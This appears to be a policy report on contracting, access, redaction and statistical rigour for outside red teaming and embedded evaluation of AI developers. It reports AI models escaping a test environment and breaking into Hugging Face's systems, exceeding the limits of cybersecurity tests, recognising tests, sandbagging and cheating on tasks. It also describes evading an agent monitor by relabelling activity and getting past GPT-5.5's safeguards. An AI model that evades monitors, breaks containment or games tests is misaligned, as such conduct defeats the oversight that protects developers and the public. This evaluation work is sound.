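| Dispute route | A contact person, executives, the board or a government body | The manager whose work the testers criticised has the last word |
| Legal protection | None, or a promise not to sue over authorised testing | The company can decide afterwards that an attack was unauthorised |

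A deployer can grant testers only the access it has. The bank can show them its filters and its instructions to the chatbot, but the developer holds the model's weights. The bank should also check that the developer's terms of use permit the attacks, since the developer might otherwise close the account during the test.

### The system, the risks and the time

Companies often offer outside testers a version close to release, because results from an earlier version may not apply to the released model. Apollo Research, for example, had a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days. On two of those days, it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

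Testing only this version may miss some behaviour, because models sometimes recognise a test and may behave better as a result. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, cite research on OpenAI's o3, whose rate of writing about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. They warn that a released model may show no trace of behaviour that testers could have seen halfway through training.

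Deployers face a simpler version of this problem. The bank's chatbot consists of a model, instructions, documents and filters, and a change to any of them can make a test result out of date. The contract should record all four and state which changes require a new test.

A fixed list of risks, which KBTG and Vulcan used, makes the price predictable and the results easier to compare. But testers who find something unexpected need time and permission to pursue it. Some developers now suggest the list themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Such guidance helps new evaluators get started, but it also lets the company influence what outsiders leave unexamined.

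The time allowed has varied widely. In March 2026 METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks, in what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. That summer METR and the research group Redwood Research went to OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits when drafts of their report left questions open. They could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

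A fixed testing period lets both sides plan, but it gives testers a reason to ignore a lead they find near the end. A flexible period ends when the testers have met agreed criteria, so nobody knows the cost in advance. With a continuous presence, testers can watch systems change and check that repairs last. However, this takes up the time of scarce evaluators, and people who share an office for years may become less critical of each other. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment for leading developers, whose internal systems change quickly. It would be excessive for the bank, which probably needs only an exercise about as long as Vulcan's and a short retest after each major change.

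Limits on the number of prompts matter as much as the number of days. Suppose a chatbot reveals customer data in one conversation out of 10,000, at random. Testers who can hold 1,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing this (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 30,000 conversations, the chance is about 95%. Testers may therefore find less in six weeks with a low daily cap than in one week without a cap.

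### Levels of access

The EU's code of practice requires outside evaluation in most cases but leaves room for argument about how much access is enough. In January 2026 researchers proposed a three-level scale to make the discussion more precise. Each level combines access to the model with information about it:

1. Black-box access with minimal information. Testers send prompts and read the answers, much as a customer does.
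2. Grey-box access with substantial information. Testers also see some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and learn more about how the developer built it.
3. White-box access with comprehensive information. Testers can examine the weights and the activity inside the model while it produces an answer.

The third level, which the scale links to the code's phrase "more innovative", probably gives the most accurate picture of the risks. It makes most sense when a model is far more capable than its predecessors or when the decision to release it depends on the result.

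A contract can also combine parts of different levels. Developers sometimes keep the weights but give testers a version of the model without its usual refusals, to show what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. They may also let testers read the chain of thought, which can change the conclusion. In Apollo Research's tests, the model Argon misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors, but it also wrote far more often about being tested, and at one point greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Testers who saw only the answers might have reported the drop in misbehaviour as good news, but the chain of thought made Apollo less confident in it.

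Some weaknesses are outside the model. At Anthropic, METR attacked the software that monitors the company's internal AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The software checked only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. METR could change one setting to relabel an agent's activity so that the software no longer checked it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Testers who could only send prompts to the model would not have found it.

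Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators usually need access to a company's systems, staff and documents to find such flaws. Engineers know about practices that nobody has written down, but they may hold back in front of an outsider. Documents can reveal that the company's own tests used weak attacks, but the company may choose which documents to show. Evaluators who can compare all three sources are more likely to notice what is missing.

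### The security case for limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. Attackers who steal an outside evaluator's password could copy a model's weights or remove its safety controls. Evaluators may overhear plans that would help a competitor, and later go to work for one. The tests themselves can also do damage. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. In some cybersecurity tests, a model's safeguards are deliberately lowered to measure what it can do.

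Those incidents are a stronger reason to control what a model can reach during a test than to limit what testers may read, because studying old logs does not give a model access to the internet. A contract can require strict isolation for live attacks and still give testers wide access to records.

Working on the developer's premises resolves much of the remaining conflict. Evaluators use company laptops, the company logs what they open, and no copies leave the building. Charnock and colleagues argue that these controls make it safer to grant deep access on site than over the internet. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

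These controls can go too far. If the company holds the evaluators' notes and decides which pages they may take home, it can see which leads they are following and can slow them down. The EU's draft rules would protect the Commission from logs that reveal what it is investigating, but a private evaluator has to negotiate for that protection.

### Staff, secrecy and pay

A company that lets outside testers into its offices will want to check who they are. It could use the check to choose lenient testers, so the contract should list the permitted grounds for refusing a tester and require the company to give its reasons in writing.

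Confidentiality clauses protect trade secrets, customers' data and unfixed weaknesses, but they do not always keep a report out of court. Charnock and colleagues note that a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A contract can require the testers to warn the company of any legal demand for their report, where the law allows it, and to ask the court to treat the report as confidential. It should also preserve the testers' right to report wrongdoing to the authorities.

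The bank will probably keep its red team's report private, but it should let the testers tell the developer about weaknesses in the underlying model, since these may affect every other company that uses it.

A commercial firm needs to be paid and usually charges a fixed fee. A non-profit with other income can refuse a fee and accept only reimbursement of its costs. It then has one less reason to please the AI company, though it may still want to be invited back.

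### Redaction and delay

The public may be told nothing about an assessment, or they may be told that it took place, given a summary of the findings, or given the findings with their evidence. Developers can more easily accept greater openness if they may remove secrets before publication. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers should be able to redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

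Companies have often had wider rights to restrict what is published. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from an agreed description of the work and its terms. In an earlier OpenAI evaluation, the company had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, though METR changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review. The wording of such a right matters more than how the company has used it in the past, because a company may use it sparingly for years and then use it fully when a finding is damaging.

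It helps if evaluators can at least tell readers how redactions affected a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR did not mark every omission of supporting detail, however. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies could not veto the report.

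Some contracts might include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings, while the public still learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. This could persuade a nervous company to take part, but it also lets the company withhold the report that the public most needs. Charnock and colleagues want guarantees that developers cannot block publication.

OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix weaknesses before publication. This is reasonable, because publishing a working attack helps attackers until the company fixes the weakness. But without a deadline, the company has little reason to hurry. A contract can set a fixed period. The researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data, for example, gave OpenAI 90 days. The contract can also allow an extension if a repair is already under way.

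### Disputes and legal protection

Testers and companies may disagree about access, redactions or whether a finding is serious. METR's public account of its first assessment at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for resolving such disagreements. Anthropic fixed one monitoring bug within 24 hours of hearing about it, but METR would have had no agreed way to escalate the matter if the company had refused. Charnock and colleagues recommend taking serious findings to a named senior employee first and then, if the response is inadequate, to the board or another oversight body. They would add a government body for exceptional cases, but admit that companies may not accept this while assessments remain voluntary.

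The contract should also include a safe harbour clause, in which the company promises not to sue testers for good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Testers need this protection because red teaming involves things that a company's terms of use normally forbid, and some of it could look like computer crime. The scope needs precise wording, since a vague one may lead cautious testers to avoid the attacks most likely to succeed.

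Uninvited researchers have no contract that could contain such a promise. Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024, as Charnock and colleagues describe, that AI companies make it publicly. Companies would commit not to sue good-faith researchers (the legal part) or suspend their accounts (the technical part). The technical part is harder to carry out, because a researcher attacking a public chatbot looks much like a criminal doing the same thing. Companies would need some way to recognise researchers, or at least to offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

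Some organisations in computer security had begun to adopt safe harbours before the proposal appeared. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that organisations treat research under their disclosure policies as authorised and promise not to sue, and several large AI developers had made such promises, mostly for conventional security flaws. A researcher who showed that a chatbot encouraged self-harm could not count on the same protection, and could still lose their account. Even invited evaluators may lack this protection. The terms that the non-profit research lab Transluce has published for its work at OpenAI do not mention a safe harbour.

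### What OpenAI promised and what it signed

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei (2026) made the pledge in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Altman soon promised "employee level" access at OpenAI.

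Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some others work for evaluators, such as Transluce and METR, that stood to gain from embedded assessments, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. The letter sets five conditions:

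1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts. The company does not own or govern them, does no other significant business with them and does not tie payment to their findings.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them state where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the board without a filter. Redaction is brief and protects only critical interests, such as security and privacy.
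4. Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December. Transluce's staff will examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating to get a high score). OpenAI must approve the staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, equipment and desks.

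Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. Apollo will check four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports.

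The main published terms for Transluce and Apollo differ from the letter in several ways:

| | Open letter | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior risk-assessment staff | A few models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and documents; OpenAI decides on further requests | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
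| Redaction | Brief, to protect critical interests | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Further limits on publication | None | No results on internal-only models | No information from staff conversations without OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
| Explaining the limits | Full openness about access and terms | Will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and can say if restrictions affected the conclusions | Can explain redactions and refused attestations |

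METR will have more freedom in its planned work, though within a narrow subject. According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR will set its own priorities within that run and can sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and the monitors' logs. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another stress test of OpenAI's monitors.

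Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models and whose investors include Anthropic, has a different role. It will monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an outside check.

None of this amounts to the promised access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the agreement's most damaging term, because internal models caused the Hugging Face incident. Transluce will be able to test at least one such model but must omit the results from its public report. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least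 some people outside OpenAI's management will read it. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee, first through OpenAI's executives and then directly if that fails.

The attestation rule in Apollo's agreement is easier to defend. An employee may be mistaken, or may speak more freely in conversation than in a formal interview, and OpenAI can reasonably object to every remark being published. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if the logs confirm it or OpenAI formally attests to it. Otherwise it can say only that OpenAI declined to attest, and how this limits its conclusions. The rule therefore does a lot of harm unless Apollo can see the relevant logs.

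NPR reported that many safety researchers criticised the programme, and Mowshowitz adds that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and that it did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Mowshowitz reads this as a possible retreat but hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised.

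The evaluators have reasons to accept the terms. Transluce will see internal information that outsiders have generally not seen, and it plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details. Apollo considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the deal. Refusing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account. Still, evaluators who accept weak terms lend the programme credibility, and the company can point to them when critics ask for more. Transluce's list of refused requests should help readers judge which consideration weighed more.

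### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic went further in October, when it began giving a METR team "employee-like" access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets about computing power and training. It therefore wants evaluators to study the material and publish reasoned conclusions.

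METR published its first results under this approach on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

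Anthropic's reason is plausible and seems to fit the categories that Amodei proposed. It is also close to the essay's purpose, since publishing ways to build AI faster would hardly help to slow the race. But readers now have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, which is more of a problem because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Another qualified evaluator with the same access might have reached a different view, and readers would have little basis for choosing between the two.

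METR did publish a disagreement with its host, Anthropic, whose framework includes an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The redaction right evidently did not prevent METR from criticising Anthropic on a point of some importance.

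Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as a second embedded evaluator. Accenture will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. The open letter would exclude an evaluator that has other significant business with the developer, so outsiders need to know how much of Accenture's other work involves Anthropic's products. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic acknowledges that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them.

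Better access does not guarantee a good test. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is itself in talks with Anthropic about a role as an evaluator.

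## Running the test and keeping evidence others can check

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how outside evaluators can get useful results from their new access. Much depends on the records testers keep. If they write down what they tried, on which system, and how they decided an attack had worked, others can check their conclusions. Without those records, readers have to trust the testers, however much access the testers had.

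### From threat model to finding

Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what they want, and what access, skill, time and money they have. For the bank's chatbot, the attacker could be a dishonest customer who wants someone else's address and will spend an evening trying to get it, or a criminal group with its own software and thousands of accounts. A chatbot that resists the customer may not resist the group, so the bank learns very little if the testers report only that it "resisted attack".

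The threat model also needs a rule for what counts as success. For example, if the test is whether the chatbot "reveals an address", the rule should cover replies that give the right street but the wrong house number. The bank and its testers should settle such cases before they see any results, because afterwards each side may have a preferred answer.

The test plan lists the testers' goals, the number of attempts at each, the people and tools involved, and the conditions for stopping. It should also explain how the testers will keep attacks away from live systems, since faulty test environments have led to real break-ins. France's national institute for AI evaluation advises evaluators to ask first which decision their work will inform and which results would change it, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*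 (2026). For the bank, the decision might be whether to let the chatbot read customers' account records.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote before February 2025, describes how the institute designed its experiments and drafted the general form of its report before it received the model. This practice, called preregistration, saves time when a release is close and makes it harder to change the rule for success once the results are in. Testers can still change the plan, but they should record the date and the reason.

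Both people and software then attack the system. The institute's experts sometimes followed set steps, such as those of a particular crime, to see how much the model would help. At other times they started from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explored how far the model could help them towards it. This gave detailed insight but was expensive, and they usually tested each scenario only once. A single attempt cannot show how often a weakness appears. Software can repeat an attack thousands of times, but it tends to miss whatever its makers did not think of. A report should therefore present the two kinds of result separately, not combine them into one percentage.

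To save time, the institute planned to start with automated tests, which took one to two weeks including the report. Worrying or surprising results would lead to more manual work and, if necessary, several weeks of expert red teaming. A weak automated test could find nothing, and the institute might then look no further. The institute called it an open question how far quick tests can replace slow ones.

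Next, a person, a simple program that searches for certain words, or another language model (often called a judge) grades the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. Government institutes from nine countries and the EU completed the document in July 2026.

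A severity rating combines the harm a weakness could cause with how easily an attacker could use it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) suggests reporting the expected cost per success where testers can measure it. If each attempt costs 10 cents and 2% of attempts work, a success costs an attacker $5 on average. That is cheap for somebody who badly wants an address, so testers should not give the finding a low rating just because the success rate is low.

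Finally, a second tester tries to reproduce the finding in fresh sessions. One failed attempt proves little, because a model's answers can vary even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. If an attack works 2% of the time, a tester who tries it 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it work. The tester would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The report should therefore give the number of successes and attempts, such as 3 successes in 150 attempts, not just say "reproduced".

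| Step | What to record | What a third person can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's aim, access, skill and budget; the rule for success | Whether the test fits the risk |
| Test plan | Goals, planned attempts, and every later change with its date, reason and author | Whether anybody dropped an awkward goal |
| System | Model version and provider, instructions, settings, tools, and which safeguards were on | Whether a retest uses the same system |
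| Attempts | Every input and output, including failures; attempts per goal; time and cost | The success rate |
| Grading | The rule, the grader's version and instructions, and its errors on a human-checked sample | Whether a different grader would agree |
| Severity | The scale and the reasons for the rating | Whether the rating is fair |
| Reproduction | Who repeated the attack, how often, and with what result | How reliably it works |

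Testers can easily discard failed attempts, but nobody can calculate a success rate without them. The provider's name matters too, because companies that host the same model may run it with different settings, which can change its abilities. The network also recommends labelling each log as a trial run or a final one. Otherwise a tester could run the same test five times and report only the best run, perhaps without meaning to. Because complete logs contain working attacks, testers usually have to restrict who sees them.

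### What an attack success rate measures

Suppose the bank's chatbot reveals an address in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A firm that makes one attempt at each goal would report about 2%. A firm that makes 50 attempts at each goal, and counts the goal as reached if any of them works, would report about 64%. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the risk from a single conversation and the second measures the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

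Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that well-known research had compared attacks that were given different numbers of attempts. One study reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of goals, against 31% for an older attack, but the new attack had 392 attempts at each goal and the older one had only one. With 392 attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The comparison therefore could not show which attack was better.

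Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, also repeated part of another study on Llama 2, an older Meta model. They asked each forbidden question 50 times, with no special technique, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the questions. The best specialised attack in the original study had reached 88%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the apparent success of the sophisticated attacks may have come from repeated attempts.

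The average also doesn't show how the successes are spread across goals. A chatbot might fail on 2% of attempts at each of 100 goals, or it might always fail on two goals and never on the other 98. With one attempt per goal, the expected average is 2% in both cases. With 50 attempts per goal, the share of goals with at least one successful attack rises to about 64% in the first case but stays at 2% in the second. The bank would also need different repairs, because two reliable failures are much easier to find and fix. Results for each goal would show which case applies.

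If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). An attacker who made 50 attempts against that system would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. As a rough rule, when every attempt fails, the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the number of attempts. This limit applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers tried, and it assumes that the attempts were independent. Sending 300 near-copies of one prompt provides much less information than 300 varied attacks.

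The range is also wide when a test has a few successes. If 2 of 100 attempts work, the 95% range for the success rate runs from about 0.6% to 7%. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), makes the same point about ordinary benchmarks. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a range of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

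Grading errors can distort the result even more. Suppose that 2% of answers are really harmful, and that the grader catches 90% of the harmful answers but also flags 5% of the safe ones. The reported rate is then

0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%.

Nearly three quarters of the flagged answers are false alarms. The grader's errors also hide improvement. If the bank cuts the true rate tenfold, to 0.2%, the reported rate falls only to about 5.2%. Readers can correct the reported rate only if they know the grader's two error rates. Subtracting 5 percentage points from 6.7% and dividing by 0.85 (the 90% minus the 5%) gives the true rate of 2%.

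Comparing two systems with the same grader can still mislead if the grader makes different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each. The grader nevertheless reports failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it misses more harmful answers from the first and wrongly flags more safe ones from the second. Real graders also behave differently from one system to another. In one study, a grader based on fixed rules gave attack success rates of 24% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT graded the answers, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed which model seemed safer.

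Some tests count harmless requests as attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful questions, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten questions about political activities. The original study had reported success rates above 80% for this category and presented them as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

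### Reporting 1% or 97% for the same chatbot

Depending on these choices, testers can report very different figures for the same chatbot without saying anything false. In the table below, a hypothetical chatbot has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt at each of 100 forbidden goals. Except where noted, the testers make one attempt per goal and grade it perfectly. The imperfect grader is the one from the example above, and its errors are independent across attempts.

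| What the testers do | Expected rate |
|---|---|
| Add 100 goals that the chatbot always refuses | 1% |
| Make one attempt per goal | 2% |
| Use the imperfect grader | 6.7% |
| Replace 20 of the goals with harmless questions and count every answer to them as a failure | About 22% |
| Make 50 attempts per goal and count any success | 64% |
| Make 50 attempts per goal and use the imperfect grader | 97% |

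A firm that wants to please its client could choose the first method, while one that hopes to sell it security software could choose the last. A firm could also make 50 attempts per goal in the first test and only one in the retest, which would lower the rate from 64% to 2% even if nothing had been fixed.

Testers can also change the reported rate by switching off the chatbot's filters, which usually raises it, by testing only in English, or by stopping early. If they develop their attacks on the same goals they later report results for, the attacks look more effective than they would be on new goals. A report that states all these choices lets readers judge them, and a client can ask for any that are missing.

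Two firms' attack success rates are comparable only if the firms attacked the same version of the system with the same safeguards, and chose goals, attempts, effort and graders in the same way. Otherwise, the client should compare the individual findings, not the percentages. The figures often can't be corrected afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the existing logs did not contain enough detail. They recommend defining exactly what a test measures, checking that each goal is harmful, and reporting the grader's errors separately for each system and type of attack. They add that red teaming does not always have to produce a number, since a few convincing examples can be valuable without one.

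### Obstacles inside the organisation

Good methods do not help much if a manager stops the test. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. They recruited participants through social networks, then asked them to suggest others. They used the first two interviews to improve the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Five participants were university researchers, two worked for outside red-teaming companies, and most of the rest worked inside technology companies. They sorted the answers into themes and identified three organisational obstacles.

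Red teams meet resistance when they find a flaw that would be expensive to fix. Eleven participants said their work began only after the developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release, when major changes are hardest. One outside red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that they should "let the blue team win" (the blue team defends the system). Another described a test of weather-prediction software in which the team paused the sensors that supplied its data. The client's leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

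Inertia means that a team finds few weaknesses because of how it works. Employees who know how their colleagues trained a model may look for weaknesses in predictable places. In one project, a manager told the testers to invent new attacks, assuming that engineers had already fixed any that were documented online. Testing only new attacks would not have shown whether the engineers had fixed the documented ones.

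Ren and colleagues call the third obstacle "mediocracy", meaning doing just enough to avoid trouble with regulators. One expert tested a government chatbot by trying to make it repeat terms from a list of four to five thousand banned ones. A system can do well on such a test and still give dangerous advice in polite language. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant, because the worst offender would attract the attention.

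Eleven of the people interviewed had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The interviews are at least a year old, and the tools have probably improved since. Participants also described the strain of looking at violent or sexual material, and most companies offered no formal psychological support for it. Tired or distressed graders may make more mistakes, so a client has a practical reason as well as a humane one to ask how a firm looks after them.

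The study shows that these pressures exist, but not how common they are. The sample is small, participants recruited others they knew, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The researchers had no independent record of what happened in the projects. The keyword lists reflect Chinese regulation in particular and may have no close equivalent elsewhere, but late testing and pressure to release on time are plausible in any country. The most striking accounts of resistance come from the two participants at outside firms, who are the most relevant to commercial red teaming but too few to represent the industry.

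Better records would have helped in some of these cases. If the contract requires the log to show who stopped a line of attack, and why, a manager can still stop it but will find it harder to hide the decision. Retesting known attacks is also worthwhile, because a later update may undo an earlier fix.

### Current guidance and where it differs

OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to first state whether they are testing what a model can do when testers try hard to bring out its abilities, how well its safeguards withstand attack, or how it compares with another model. For a comparison, testers should keep the tasks, budget and grading fixed. For the other two, they should use the strongest credible set-up, including what OpenAI calls the harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it retry after mistakes.

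The choice of harness can change the result. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a method that got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards on all the malicious requests OpenAI supplied, and they built a custom harness to apply it automatically. Testers who only typed prompts by hand might have concluded that the safeguards were much stronger. The computing budget also affects the result. In another of the institute's tests, giving models ten times as much computing effort improved their performance by up to 59%, and they were still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI says evaluators should describe such a result as a lower bound. It also warns that an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the risk from attackers who could never obtain that much computing power.

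OpenAI also lists ways a score can mislead. The model may refuse the task, may have seen the answers in training, or may cheat. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A model may also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control samples. As in Apollo's tests of Argon, this makes the good behaviour somewhat less reassuring.

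The playbook is useful and includes some examples that are unflattering to OpenAI, but OpenAI is also the company under test. It asks those who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. This makes sense because customers are likely to use the models that way, but evaluators should be free to add other set-ups. The playbook does not settle how to test for misaligned behaviour, the subject of much of the recent embedded work.

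The network's document gives more detail on everyday record keeping and less on attacks. It covers automated testing of models, mostly for capability, and explicitly leaves out red teaming and most of the extra problems of testing agents. A firm that follows it has good habits but cannot cite this as proof that a red-team exercise was sound. According to the AI Security Institute, the network plans to focus particularly on agents next.

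Some of its advice also applies well to red teaming. It advises evaluators to develop their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, which they have not looked at while tuning. It suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final result. A red team could divide its goals in the same way, though this would make a small project's results less precise. With 100 goals, it might have only 25 left for the final test, and if all 25 attempts failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 11%. The network leaves open what evaluators with little money should prioritise.

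The guidance also differs on what evaluators should disclose. The network and ISED both want them to report the uncertainty in their results, and ISED adds any conflicts of interest. OpenAI's list of what future standards should require mentions neither, although it goes into more detail on the harness, the budget and signs of cheating. OpenAI also makes disclosure subject to security and confidentiality concerns. ISED calls for maximum transparency, except for dangerous material, such as working attacks, and test questions that developers could train on. A client can combine the lists, because OpenAI's doesn't prevent a tester from adding a confidence interval or naming its investors.

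None of these records helps if the test measures the wrong thing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators organise their work around verifying or disproving the developer's safety claims. If a developer claims that its monitoring catches every attempt a model makes to disable it, evaluators know that they need the monitor's logs and a series of staged attempts, and that one missed attempt would disprove the claim. A claim that the monitoring is "robust" is much harder to test, because the developer could dismiss almost any failure as an exception.

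## Reporting findings and following them to a fix

After a red-team exercise, the firm usually writes one full report for its client. The client may use that report to prepare a filing for a regulator and then a summary for the public. Each version tends to be shorter than the one before, and the client usually decides what to cut, even when its system failed the test.

### Three versions of the same finding

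The full report should let the client's engineers repeat every attack without asking the testers how. It therefore needs the scope, dates, complete testing records and a list of anything the testers could not examine. *Audit Cards* (2025) points out that audits work only if the underlying evaluations are rigorous and feed into decisions, so the report should also state which decision each finding affects. The working attacks belong in a separate annex that only a few people can open.

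A regulator needs enough information to check the company's conclusions: who did the testing and on what terms, how they did it, the numbers behind the results, and how the company responded. METR (2025) published a template for companies that follow the EU code of practice, with separate headings for model reports, record keeping and public documentation.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses outside assessors that an oversight body would designate and supervise. It proposes that this body receive the same full report as the company, including confidential material, so that it could hold the company to any repairs. If an assessment covers both a model and a product built on it, the developer and the deployer would each receive the findings about their own system, without the other's secrets.

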